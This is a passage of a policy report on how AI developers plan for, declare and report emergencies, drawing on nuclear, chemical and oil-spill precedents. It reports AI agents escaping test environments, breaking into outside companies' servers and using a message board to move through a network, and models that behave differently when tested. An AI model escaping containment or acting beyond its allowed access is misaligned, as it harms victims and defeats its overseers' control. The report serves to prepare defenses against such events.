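The escape and the near miss could count as reportable incidents in California and New York if the model deceived its developer and this materially increased the catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send both states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and these might include the alarming test result. The summaries are normally due every three months, so a state could learn of the result after the model's release. The EU code requires developers to report near misses only when they are part of a pattern connected with a serious incident.

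Many other events are reportable only in Europe. If an agent breaks into another company and does $10 million of damage without hurting anyone, it may not have caused a critical safety incident in either state, but the EU code would give the developer five days to report the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach. That deadline would apply even if the model was still in training, because the code covers a model's entire lifecycle. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) notes that the European Commission treats the main pre-training run as the start of that lifecycle. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter rules want California to lower its threshold to cover incidents like the year's hackings.

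None of these reporting rules sets a deadline for telling the victim. A developer whose agent has broken into a company could meet every deadline in the table without ever contacting that company. Other laws may set a deadline for telling the victim, for example if personal data leaks.

### Warning other developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has announced an agreement under which members share information about dangers in their models. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement covers flaws that could compromise AI safety or security, threats involving unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It applies only to risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

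The agreement clearly covers a bypass prompt that works on several companies' models. It would also cover an alarming result in mid-training if the capability were dangerous enough, so in this respect it is broader than the legal deadlines. It less clearly covers an agent's escape from a test, because it deals with outsiders who gain access to a model. A member could still report the flaw in the test environment that made the escape possible.

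The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. Without published figures, outsiders can't tell how many warnings members have exchanged, if any. Some secrecy makes sense because a warning about an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but the Forum could safely publish the number of warnings and how quickly members sent them. The agreement also doesn't bind companies outside the Forum. The institute found no public evidence that xAI, for example, systematically shares such information with other companies.

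Governments mostly depend on developers' voluntary commitments to learn about dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for instance, states that the company aims to share information with authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated material risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

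### An ambulance dispatch failure

The following incident is invented. On Tuesday 2 March 2027, a developer in San Francisco is training an agent. Some of the machines are in New York, which brings the model under the RAISE Act, and the developer has signed the EU code. At 2:05 p.m. Pacific time the agent escapes and logs in to the servers of a Dutch company that runs dispatch software for ambulances. Staff halt the agent at 2:15, but by then the dispatch software has stopped working. At 3 p.m., midnight in the Netherlands, staff learn from the developer's logs that the agent caused the failure.

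Nobody is known to have been hurt, so neither state requires a report yet. The EU code gives the company five days from 3 p.m. to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A two-day deadline also applies if the disruption is serious and "irreversible". The company's lawyer can't tell whether it is, so the commander works to the two-day deadline.

At 10 a.m. on Wednesday, the Dutch company calls to say that a patient has died after an ambulance arrived late. Dispatchers are still working by hand. The deadlines in California and New York now start.

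| Latest time | Who hears | What they need to know | Reason for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 3:05 p.m. | The dispatch company | The account the agent used, the times, what to disable | Patients are in danger |
| Tuesday, 3:30 p.m. | Dutch emergency and cybersecurity authorities | Which regions may need extra dispatchers or help from their neighbours | Patients are in danger |
| Tuesday evening | Other developers | The flaw that let the agent out | Frontier Model Forum agreement, with no published deadline |
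| Wednesday afternoon | The public | What happened, what the company has stopped, what it doesn't know | The company's own choice |
| Thursday 4 March, 10 a.m. | An appropriate public safety authority | The continuing danger to patients | 24 hours, California and New York |
| Thursday 4 March, 3 p.m. | EU AI Office | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model and evidence of its role, the response, advice for the authorities | 2 days, EU code |
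| Saturday 6 March, 10 a.m. | New York's Department of Financial Services | The date, a short description, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use | 72 hours, RAISE Act |
| Thursday 18 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | The same items as New York | 15 days, SB 53 |

The Thursday report to the AI Office also meets the five-day deadline for reporting the break-in and, if it includes the death, the ten-day deadline for that. The developer can report the root cause later. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The developer would do better to send the same basic facts to every authority on Thursday than to write four reports on four schedules. It can amend its reports in California and New York later.

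None of the three rules sets a deadline for the two most urgent calls. If the patient had survived unharmed, California and New York might never have received a report.

The developer could also argue that it never lost control, since it stopped the agent within ten minutes. Neither state law defines "loss of control", and the argument would succeed under the strict meaning used in the *International AI Safety Report*. But the California attorney general, who enforces SB 53, seems to use a broader meaning. In a separate lawsuit against OpenAI, the state says the company admitted it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A developer that relied on the strict meaning to avoid reporting would take a considerable risk.

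### The risks of early notice

An early warning will sometimes be wrong. The dispatch company might spend a night looking for damage that another intruder caused, or that doesn't exist. That does much less harm than leaving ambulances without directions, and the developer can say in its first warning how sure it is. The law also allows for mistakes. In both states, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply to a developer's good-faith statement if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Under the EU code, a developer that lacks some of the required information records this in its report.

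Early warnings could also overwhelm the people who receive them. A hospital that received vague alerts every few days would probably start ignoring them. But if five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, a state office would receive 400, or about eight a week, which a small staff could read. The threshold for telling a regulator can therefore be lower than for warning organisations that have to act on the message.

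Fear of panic is a weaker reason to wait. Sociologists who study disasters have generally found panic to be rare, and people tend to respond sensibly when a warning tells them what to do. CalMatters reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 "set off a panic" by warning that AI could kill all humans, but that warning didn't tell people how to protect themselves. A better reason for care is that details of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. A developer can leave those details out of its public statement and still give them to regulators, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests in both states.

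Legal exposure is the hardest of these risks to dismiss. NPR reports that California's lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and the figure of more than 80 incidents came from what the company told the attorney general's office. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also calls OpenAI's public statements about the Hugging Face attack "self-serving". A cautious lawyer at another developer could conclude that saying as little as possible is safer.

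Disclosing little also creates legal risk. California has sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about the safety of its products and alleging that there have been more incidents than the company has disclosed. The state has yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. On 16 September, two months before the state sued, the company published a new disclosure framework and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reports.

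The penalties for failing to report are small compared with the cost of a major lawsuit, so a company may decide to stay quiet whenever the law is unclear. SB 53 allows a penalty of at most $1 million for a failure to report, which is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face it. New York allows up to $3 million for repeated violations.

The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this may not hold in practice. Legislators could go further by barring the use of a prompt report as evidence against the company that sent it, while leaving the company liable for what its model did. In a related arrangement, US pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Barring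 reports as evidence may make it harder for victims to prove their case, so the protection should cover only the report and not the underlying logs.

A developer can reduce the delay without new laws by having its lawyers approve the wording of a first warning months in advance. The lawyers can leave blanks for the account, the times and the phone number, so that the commander can send the warning within minutes.

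## What does nuclear power teach about declaring and rehearsing emergencies?

US nuclear plants have 15 minutes to warn state and local authorities of an emergency because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, pumps that supplied water to one of its reactors stopped. A relief valve opened to let out pressure, then stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with nothing to separate the important ones from the rest. The control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

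The plant didn't declare an emergency until nearly 7 a.m. The worst confusion outside the plant came two days later, when a helicopter measured a high radiation level directly above its vent stack. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had just calculated the same figure for people on the ground, and they took the match as confirmation of their estimate. They advised the state to evacuate everyone within 10 miles. Pennsylvania's governor called the NRC's chairman, who told him an evacuation was unnecessary, but later that day the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave. About 144,000 people left the area. Local officials had plans for a 5-mile evacuation and spent the weekend trying to write one for 20 miles, which would have involved about 650,000 people, 13 hospitals and a prison.

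President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the NRC and its predecessor had given emergency planning a low priority because officials trusted the reactors' safeguards and didn't want to alarm the public. A plant could open in a state that had no approved emergency plan. The commission recommended requiring an approved state plan before a plant could open, and putting a single agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), in charge of planning outside the plants. Gruetzemacher complains that almost all work on AI incidents concerns prevention, and much the same was true of the nuclear industry in 1978.

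### A plan as a condition of operating

The NRC proposed new emergency planning rules in September and December 1979, held four regional workshops on them, and published the final version on 19 August 1980 (NRC, *Emergency Planning*, 1980). A new plant can't get an operating licence unless the NRC finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency, according to the government's online edition of the rule (eCFR, *Emergency plans*). FEMA reviews the state and local plans, and the NRC reviews the plant's own. If the NRC later finds that a working plant no longer meets this standard, the operator has four months to correct the faults before the commission considers shutting the plant down.

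The rule sets sixteen planning standards. The table groups them by purpose and suggests what each group would mean for an AI developer.

| Purpose (standards) | What a nuclear plan must provide | Counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| People (1, 2, 3, 15, 16) | Clear responsibilities, enough staff on every shift, arrangements for outside help, training, someone to keep the plan current | An incident commander, a full roster, contacts at cloud companies |
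| Warning (4, 5, 6, 7) | Standard emergency classes, prepared messages, working communications, advice to residents before anything happens | Published severity levels, first warnings that lawyers have already approved |
| Equipment (8, 9) | Emergency facilities, and means of estimating how far radiation has spread | Forensic tools, and logs that show which systems an agent reached |
| Protection (10, 11, 12) | Evacuation and shelter, dose limits for emergency workers, medical care | Ways to withdraw a model, with fallbacks for hospitals and other critical customers |
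| Recovery and practice (13, 14) | Plans for return, regular drills and exercises, correction of the faults they reveal | Restart conditions, and drills with the same follow-up |

Nothing in the right-hand column depends on reactor physics, and a developer could prepare all of it now. The rule also makes the planning requirements depend on the stage of the project. A plant may load fuel and run tests at up to 5% of full power once the NRC has approved the on-site arrangements, but it needs approved plans for the surrounding area before it goes above that level. A regulator could similarly require a developer to show, before a training run begins, that it can halt the run, and to have agreed on warnings with outside organisations before the model gets access to the internet.

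Emergency plans mattered because nuclear plants could not operate without them, as the Shoreham plant on Long Island showed. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that no plan could evacuate its residents in time and refused to take part in one. The owner finished the plant for more than $5 billion and ran it at low power, but agreed in 1989 to close it. The plant never operated commercially.

By then the NRC had changed the rule so that a state or county could no longer block a licence simply by refusing to take part in emergency planning. Under its "Realism Rule", described in *Regulations, Guidance, and Generic Communications*, the commission assumes that local officials would do their best in a real emergency and would generally follow the plant owner's plan. An AI law that made approval depend on outsiders' cooperation would need a similar provision, since a cloud company or a rival developer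 might refuse for its own reasons.

### From an instrument reading to a siren

A nuclear plant's emergency plan sorts events into four classes. *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, lists them from least to most serious as unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Operators choose the class by checking emergency action levels, the conditions that require them to declare each class. The examples below all involve a loss of the electricity that runs the cooling pumps. The exact figures vary a little between plants.

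| Class | Condition of the plant | Action level for a loss of power |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Something has happened that could affect safety, with no release expected that would need a response off the site | All outside power has been off for 15 minutes |
| Alert | Safety has fallen substantially, or might | Only one source of power has been left for 15 minutes |
| Site area emergency | Major functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | The emergency circuits have had no power for 15 minutes |
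| General emergency | The core is melting or soon may, and radiation could reach people beyond the site | The circuits have no power, and staff don't expect to restore it within about four hours |

An operator can answer most of these questions by reading a dial and a clock. The emergency class doesn't depend on who caused the power cut or how bad anyone thinks the publicity would be.

*Appendix E to Part 50*, which CustomsMobile reprints as it stood in late August 2026, sets the time limits. The company must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after operators have indications that the plant has passed an action level. It then has 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. A separate rule requires it to call the NRC immediately afterwards, and no later than an hour after the declaration. Once officials decide to warn the public, the sirens or other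 alert system should reach essentially everyone within 10 miles in about 15 minutes. The steps from the first indications to the public warning should therefore take no more than about 45 minutes, plus the time officials need to decide. At Three Mile Island, the declaration alone took almost three hours.

Two details of the rule would improve the AI laws. The clock starts when the indications are available, even if nobody has looked at them, whereas under California's SB 53 it starts only when the developer "discovers" the incident. Operators can also start repairs at once, but they must still declare an emergency even if they fix the plant within the 15 minutes. Without a similar requirement, an engineer at an AI developer who halts an escaped agent within ten minutes might be tempted to tell nobody.

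The operator also discusses and agrees on the initial action levels with state and local governments. The NRC approves them, and the parties review them together every year, so a county official who hears "site area emergency" knows roughly what it means.

Two planning zones surround each large plant. Within about 10 miles, the main danger is a passing cloud of radioactive material, and the plan covers evacuation and shelter. Within about 50 miles, the plan covers protecting food and water. The operator gives residents of the inner zone basic instructions every year and estimates how long they would need to leave. If population growth adds 25% or 30 minutes to the longest estimate, whichever is less, the operator has to revise the analysis. An AI developer could use a similar trigger for its fallbacks and re-time the switch to an older model whenever its number of critical customers grows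 by a quarter.

### Grading the rehearsals

Real emergencies are too rare to keep staff in practice. US plants declared 29 unusual events and three alerts in 2013, and nothing more serious, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*. The country had about 100 reactors, so at that rate a reactor would have an alert about once every 33 years, and many operators will go through a whole career without one.

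Each plant site therefore rehearses every two years in an exercise with full participation by the state and local governments in the inner zone. In *Production and Utilization Facilities; Emergency Planning and Preparedness Exercise Requirements* (1996), the NRC kept this interval but gave plants more freedom over their training between exercises. A footnote in the Federal Register (2005) quotes the requirement that exercises test the timing and content of procedures, emergency equipment, communications, the public warning system, and whether staff know their duties.

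Since 2011, the rules have also required operators to vary their drills so that they aren't too easy. Over an eight-year cycle, the scenarios must include an attack on the site, an accident that escalates very quickly, and an event with little or no release of radiation. Without the last kind, every drill would end in a general emergency, and staff would learn to wait for it. The scenarios must also be unpredictable enough that participants don't respond before they have seen the evidence.

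FEMA evaluates the governments, and NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff. The inspectors pay particular attention to the meeting where the operator criticises its own performance. An operator that notices and corrects a mistake fares much better than one that doesn't notice it. This gives staff a reason to report failures, which a simple pass mark would not.

Between exercises, the NRC tracks two measures of staff performance. The first is the share of classifications, notifications and recommendations to the public that staff made correctly and on time over the previous two years, in drills and real events. A plant at 90% or more gets ordinary oversight, and one between 70% and 90% gets extra inspections. Below 70%, the NRC responds more strongly. The second is the share of key emergency staff who took part in a drill or real event over the same period, with thresholds of 80% and 60%.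 These thresholds date from before March 2026, when the NRC approved a leaner inspection programme, according to the American Nuclear Society.

Suppose a plant's staff have 60 such decisions to make over two years. They pass with exactly 90% if they make six mistakes, but a seventh would lower their score to 88%, and they could then expect more inspectors.

Nuclear regulators can accept a pass mark of 90% because plant designers must meet their limit on core damage without counting the benefit of evacuation, so the emergency plan is an additional protection. An AI developer that relied on its emergency response to meet a risk threshold might need the response to succeed 999 times in 1,000. An AI regulator could instead require developers to meet the threshold before counting the benefit of emergency response.

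The score can also be inflated, because operators write many of the scenarios and a plant that adds easy drills will raise its average. An AI developer could do this far more easily, by running thousands of nearly identical automated tests. A regulator that copied the statistic would have to count only drills that require staff to make decisions, and would probably have to write some of the scenarios itself.

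### What Fukushima added

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A tsunami then disabled nearly all of the plant's backup power, flooding most of the emergency generators and knocking out batteries. The reactors had shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and without cooling three cores melted over the following days.

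In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered US plants to prepare for a similar loss of power and cooling, whatever the cause. Each plant first relies on its installed equipment, then on portable pumps, generators and hoses that it stores nearby and protects from floods and earthquakes. For longer emergencies, the industry built two shared warehouses, in Memphis and Phoenix, which can deliver more equipment to any US plant within about 24 hours. Standard fittings let the same pump connect at every plant. The NRC made the main requirements permanent in 2019.

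AI developers can usefully prepare for the loss of a function without guessing how it will be lost. Responders may be unable to log in, trust the company's chat, or stop an agent with the usual command, and for most purposes they can find out why later. A developer could keep a separate set of phones, a printed contact list, and a way to disconnect a data centre by hand. It should store these where an intruder or an agent with administrator access can't reach them. Developers could also share resources such as clean computers for examining a model and specialists in tracing an agent's actions. Help that arrives after a day would be too late to contain an agent, but it could still shorten the investigation and recovery.

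Fukushima also showed that protective measures can do great harm. Authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath, many of them among elderly people moved from hospitals and nursing homes, while Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation. The NRC is considering whether to change the practice of notifying authorities within 15 minutes and normally recommending protective action at the same time, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm*. An AI developer that withdraws a model from a hospital faces a smaller version of this problem. It should set separate deadlines for warning the hospital and withdrawing the model, because a quick warning lets the hospital prepare but a quick withdrawal might hurt patients.

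### The four classes applied to an agent

Besides power failures, nuclear operators watch three barriers between the fuel and the public: the metal tubes that hold the fuel, the sealed cooling system, and the containment building. The plant declares an alert if the tubes or the cooling system is damaged, a site area emergency if any two barriers fail, and a general emergency if two have failed and the third has failed or may fail.

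An AI developer can also count barriers. A test agent might have to escape its test environment, then get past the boundary of the company's network, and then defeat the company's ability to halt it. The mapping below is an illustration that no developer or regulator has adopted. It counts barriers, whereas the earlier severity scale lists separate triggers.

| Class | AI event | Who hears within 15 minutes of the declaration |
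|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | All three barriers hold, but the agent has tried to get past one, or monitoring has been down for 15 minutes | The incident commander |
| Alert | The agent has left its test environment and is still inside the company's network | Response team, security staff, a director |
| Site area emergency | The agent has reached another organisation's computers, and the company can still halt it | The victim and a national cybersecurity agency |
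| General emergency | The agent is running outside the company, and an order to halt it has failed or may fail | The same, plus cloud companies and other developers |

On this mapping, OpenAI's agents caused a site area emergency when they ran code on Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Staff following nuclear rules would have warned Hugging Face within half an hour of the first clear indication. But the alert that set off OpenAI's response didn't come until 19 July, after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion. A 15-minute limit is of little use if a company's monitors don't detect that a barrier has failed.

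The agents' message board in June would have counted as an alert because the agents used it to move through the network. The staff on call would not have had to judge the agents' motives.

The mapping works badly for stolen weights. A thief who copies a model takes it past all three barriers at once, so the company would go straight to a general emergency with no time to prepare. The mapping also doesn't cover an alarming test result in mid-training, when every barrier is intact but the model inside them has become more dangerous. Nuclear rules address part of this problem by requiring action levels to cover hostile acts against the plant, whatever the state of the reactor. A developer likewise needs triggers for intruders and test results, in addition to those based on its barriers.

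### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear action levels depend on instruments that measure the danger directly. Instruments can mislead, as they did at Three Mile Island, but a pressure gauge's reading doesn't change because someone is watching it, as some models' test results do. An AI developer has far more records than a reactor operator, often including every command an agent has run, but it has no instrument that measures how dangerous the agent is. A developer can build reasonably good instruments for monitoring the barriers, because a connection to a forbidden address either happened or didn't, but it can't yet do the same for a model's capabilities and intentions.

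Right after shutdown, a reactor's fuel still produces about 6% of its full-power heat, falling to less than 1% within a day. Engineers can therefore calculate how long the water will last without pumps, so "no power within four hours" can serve as a trigger for declaring an emergency. AI developers have no equivalent way to calculate how soon an agent will find its next password. They do have one advantage, because a model that has stopped produces nothing further and needs no cooling, but it is hard to know that every copy has stopped.

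A nuclear plant also stays in one place, so its operator knows which counties to call and has called them in drills for years. An escaped AI agent could turn up on any company's servers in any country, so a developer can't rehearse with every possible victim. It can still rehearse with the organisations it would need in nearly every case, such as the large cloud companies, a national cybersecurity agency and the other frontier developers. Calls to victims who have never heard of the scheme will take longer, and the message must make sense to them without any background.

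Nuclear power's long experience may be the hardest thing for AI developers to match. US reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1980, mostly with designs that change slowly, and operators share what goes wrong. An AI developer may replace its best model several times a year, and a new agent may attempt an escape that was beyond the previous year's agent. Fixed action levels would therefore go out of date quickly. Reviewing them with the authorities once a year is enough for a reactor, but an AI developer would have to do so with each major model.

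Writers on AI governance have mostly used the nuclear comparison for purposes other than emergency planning. Wasil and colleagues take from it the burden of proof and the idea of a numerical limit on risk. They also cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory of accidents in complex, tightly connected systems after Three Mile Island, and they expect advanced AI to be hard to govern for similar reasons. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the four industries it examines. Both could cause more harm than any company could pay for. The paper concludes that developers should document how they deal with risks, and that federal certification could bring a cap on liability, as US law provides for nuclear accidents.

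Neither of these arguments depends on emergency classes or drills, so neither shows that nuclear triggers would work for AI. Kierans and colleagues do offer a warning relevant to both classes and drills, citing research on Japan before Fukushima which found that formal compliance hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A developer could likewise meet every time limit in its plan while avoiding any test that might trigger one. They also acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe are less clear for AI than for reactors. They reject the analogy with nuclear weapons, partly because, as critics have pointed out, weapons are centrally controlled and have clear physical limits.

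### Rules that may soon change

The American system is under revision. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) created an alternative set of emergency rules for such facilities. Under these rules, the NRC judges an operator more by what its staff can do than by whether its plan contains each prescribed item. On 1 July 2026 the commission proposed making these rules available to every type of reactor, with planning zones that fit each design (NRC, 2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the proposal would keep the core requirement of reasonable assurance but give operators more freedom over warning systems, changes to their plans and the exercise they hold before opening. The commission plans to publish the final rule on 26 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected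 NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

This newer approach probably suits AI better than the sixteen standards do, because frontier developers differ in how they train, test and sell their models, and a detailed list would soon be out of date. A regulator could require each developer to show, in a drill it hasn't seen before, that it can detect an escape, declare an emergency and reach a victim within a set time.

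Performance rules require more judgment from the regulator, however. Its staff have to decide whether a scenario was realistic and whether the result means anything, and for AI they would have to do so without the NRC's decades of records. The NRC itself is having trouble keeping such people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. A new AI regulator would have to hire its first experts from a small field, competing with the companies it would examine.

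## What do chemical plants, an oil well and a trading firm show about untested plans?

Since 1980, US nuclear plants have had to give their neighbours basic emergency instructions every year. Chemical plants in most countries had no such duty in 1984. On the night of 2 December that year, people living near a pesticide factory in Bhopal, in central India, woke up choking and didn't know why.

### What Bhopal's neighbours didn't know

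The factory belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American chemical company. Water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, and set off a reaction that heated the tank until vapour escaped. *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*, a medical paper, cites an estimate of about 40 tons released over 90 minutes. The vapour was heavier than air, so it spread along the ground through the crowded settlements nearby.

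Estimates of the harm vary widely. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* puts the death toll at more than 3,800. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports that the gas reached more than 500,000 people, and cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The uncertainty is partly due to a lack of planning, which left nobody equipped to measure how much gas each person had breathed.

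Hospitals had far more patients than they could treat, and at first doctors didn't know which gas had injured them. Residents didn't know how to protect themselves. Methyl isocyanate reacts quickly with liquid water, so a wet cloth over the nose and mouth would have helped a little. People who ran breathed in more of the gas. The company could have told residents this years earlier at almost no cost.

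The plant had also become more dangerous since the authorities approved it. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, they had allowed it only to mix pesticides from ingredients imported in fairly small quantities, on a site zoned for light industry. Competition later led the company to make the ingredients itself. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* recounts that the plant then lost money, and managers cut staff, training and the maintenance of safeguards such as the tanks' refrigeration. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had been publishing warnings about the plant since 1982. Kroll and colleagues count Bhopal among the disasters in which people knew of the hazards beforehand but didn't act on them, for social, political and economic reasons.

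### The rules after Bhopal

The US Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The Environmental Protection Agency's *What is EPCRA?* explains that the law covers emergency planning and requires companies to report on their hazardous chemicals. Each state has an emergency response commission and local planning committees, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Congress Requires Governments to Inform the Public About Toxic Pollutants*. A company may keep a chemical's identity secret from the public, but in a medical emergency it must tell the treating doctor or nurse immediately and settle the confidentiality agreement afterwards.

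In 1996 the EPA added the Risk Management Program, which now covers about 11,500 sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Each site has to work out what an accident could do to its surroundings and plan a response. The EPA first required these sites to rehearse their plans in 2017, 33 years after the Bhopal disaster.

Europe's rules began before Bhopal, with the Seveso directive of 1982. It followed a 1976 accident in which a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud containing dioxin. The authorities took about ten days to learn what was in the cloud. The directive's current version, from 2012, requires that people who could be affected by an accident at one of the most hazardous sites receive safety instructions at least every five years, without having to ask.

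The table shows how often sites must hold exercises. The US intervals come from EPA's *Risk Management Program Emergency Response Exercises* (2026). In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through a scenario without operating equipment.

| Rule | Exercise | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| US, all covered sites | Call everyone on the emergency contact list | Every year |
| US, sites that respond with their own staff | Tabletop exercise | At least every 3 years, with the first due before 21 December 2026 |
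| US, sites that respond with their own staff | Field exercise, in which staff deploy equipment | At least every 10 years, with the first due by 15 March 2027 |
| EU, most hazardous sites | Test of the site's own plan and the local authorities' plan | At least every 3 years |

An AI developer could run the same yearly phone exercise in an afternoon. The caller first says three times that the call is an exercise, notes who answered and when, and then corrects the plan. If one number in ten goes out of date each year, an uncorrected list of 40 contacts will have about 4 bad numbers after one year and 14 after four.

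Ten years between field exercises would be far too long for AI. Even at a chemical plant, someone could work for nine years without seeing one, and a frontier developer might replace its best model 20 times in that period. The US rule also exempts sites that rely on the local fire service from tabletop and field exercises. An AI developer that expects outsiders to contain its model needs to rehearse with them more often, because it controls less of the response.

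In February 2026, the EPA proposed keeping the ten-year field exercise but relaxing other parts of the program, according to its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention*. Sites would no longer have to give people hazard information on request, and the agency would instead publish limited information through an online tool. The proposal would also remove requirements on employees' authority to stop work and on backup power for monitoring equipment. The Office of Management and Budget lists the change at the proposed stage in its 2026 agenda.

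The EPA estimates savings of roughly $240 million a year, or about $20,000 a site, and argues that there may be no data showing that these requirements reduce accidents. Missing data is a weak argument against measures for rare disasters, because Bhopal-sized accidents are so uncommon that a useful safeguard could go decades without a visible effect on accident statistics. The agency's security concern is stronger, because details of where a plant keeps its chemicals could also help an attacker.

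### A safety sheet for agents

Chemical companies supply a safety data sheet with each hazardous product, so that a firefighter who has never seen the product knows what to do. An AI developer could prepare a similar sheet for organisations that its agents could reach. The version below is an illustration.

| Question | Methyl isocyanate | An agent trained to find software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| What could reach us? | A toxic vapour that stays close to the ground | A program that tries passwords and exploits flaws, day and night |
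| How would we recognise it? | Burning eyes, coughing | Traffic from the network addresses that the developer uses for tests |
| How much is there? | The tons in storage | The number of agents that can run at once |
| What should we do first? | Cover the nose and mouth with a wet cloth, and move out of the wind's path | Block those addresses, cancel passwords, keep the logs |
| Whom do we call? | The plant and the fire service | A number that a person answers at night |

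If Hugging Face had had such a sheet in July 2026, its staff could have compared the addresses in their logs with OpenAI's and phoned OpenAI to ask about them. The sheet would have helped less if the agents had reached Hugging Face through someone else's servers, as capable intruders usually do. The developer would also have to send a new version whenever it gave its agents new abilities, or the sheet would describe only what the agents could do before.

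The developer shouldn't publish its list of test addresses, which might help an attacker disguise an intrusion as an accident. It could send the list only to the security teams of organisations it has checked. It could handle commercial secrets in the way the American rule on medical emergencies does. A victim trying to expel an agent should immediately get the technical details it needs, and the lawyers can arrange confidentiality later.

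### Deepwater Horizon's plan without equipment

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion that followed killed 11 people on the drilling rig, Deepwater Horizon, which sank two days later. Oil flowed from the seabed, about 5,000 feet down, for 87 days.

The well had an emergency shut-off, a tower of valves on the seabed called a blowout preventer. Its steel blades were meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. Investigators found that the pipe had bent off-centre, so the blades couldn't cut it cleanly and the well stayed open.

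BP also had a spill plan, which the government had approved in 2009. The plan listed walruses among the animals to protect, although none live in the Gulf, and named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. In it, BP claimed access to equipment that could collect nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day from the water. By the government's later estimate, 4.9 million barrels escaped and skimming ships collected about 3% of them, or roughly 150,000 barrels over the whole summer. That is less than a third of the claimed daily capacity. The officials who approved the plan could have caught the error about walruses by reading it, but testing the skimming claim would have required sending out ships.

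Neither BP nor anyone else had equipment ready to close off a well at that depth, so engineers had to design much of it while the oil was flowing.

| Began | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | Underwater robots try to close the blowout preventer | The valves don't seal the well |
| 7 May | Crews lower a steel dome over the main leak | Ice-like crystals of gas and water clog it |
| 16 May | Robots push a tube into the broken pipe | It collects a small part of the oil |
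| 26 May | Ships pump heavy mud and debris into the well | BP gives up after three days |
| 3 June | Robots cut the pipe and fit a loose cap | It collects more of the oil, but the leak continues |
| 12 July | Robots fit a capping stack, a set of heavy valves that locks onto the well | The flow stops on 15 July |

Bad measurements made the work harder. For weeks the official estimate of the flow was 5,000 barrels a day, when the true figure was above 50,000. Mud pumped from above is much less likely to hold back a flow that large. BP later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over what it had said about the flow rate.

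On average, the well released about 56,000 barrels of oil a day, or nearly 400,000 a week. Each week of delay therefore added about one and a half times what the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled in Alaska in 1989. A capping stack that could reach the well within three weeks would have prevented about three quarters of the spill.

### The shared capping stacks

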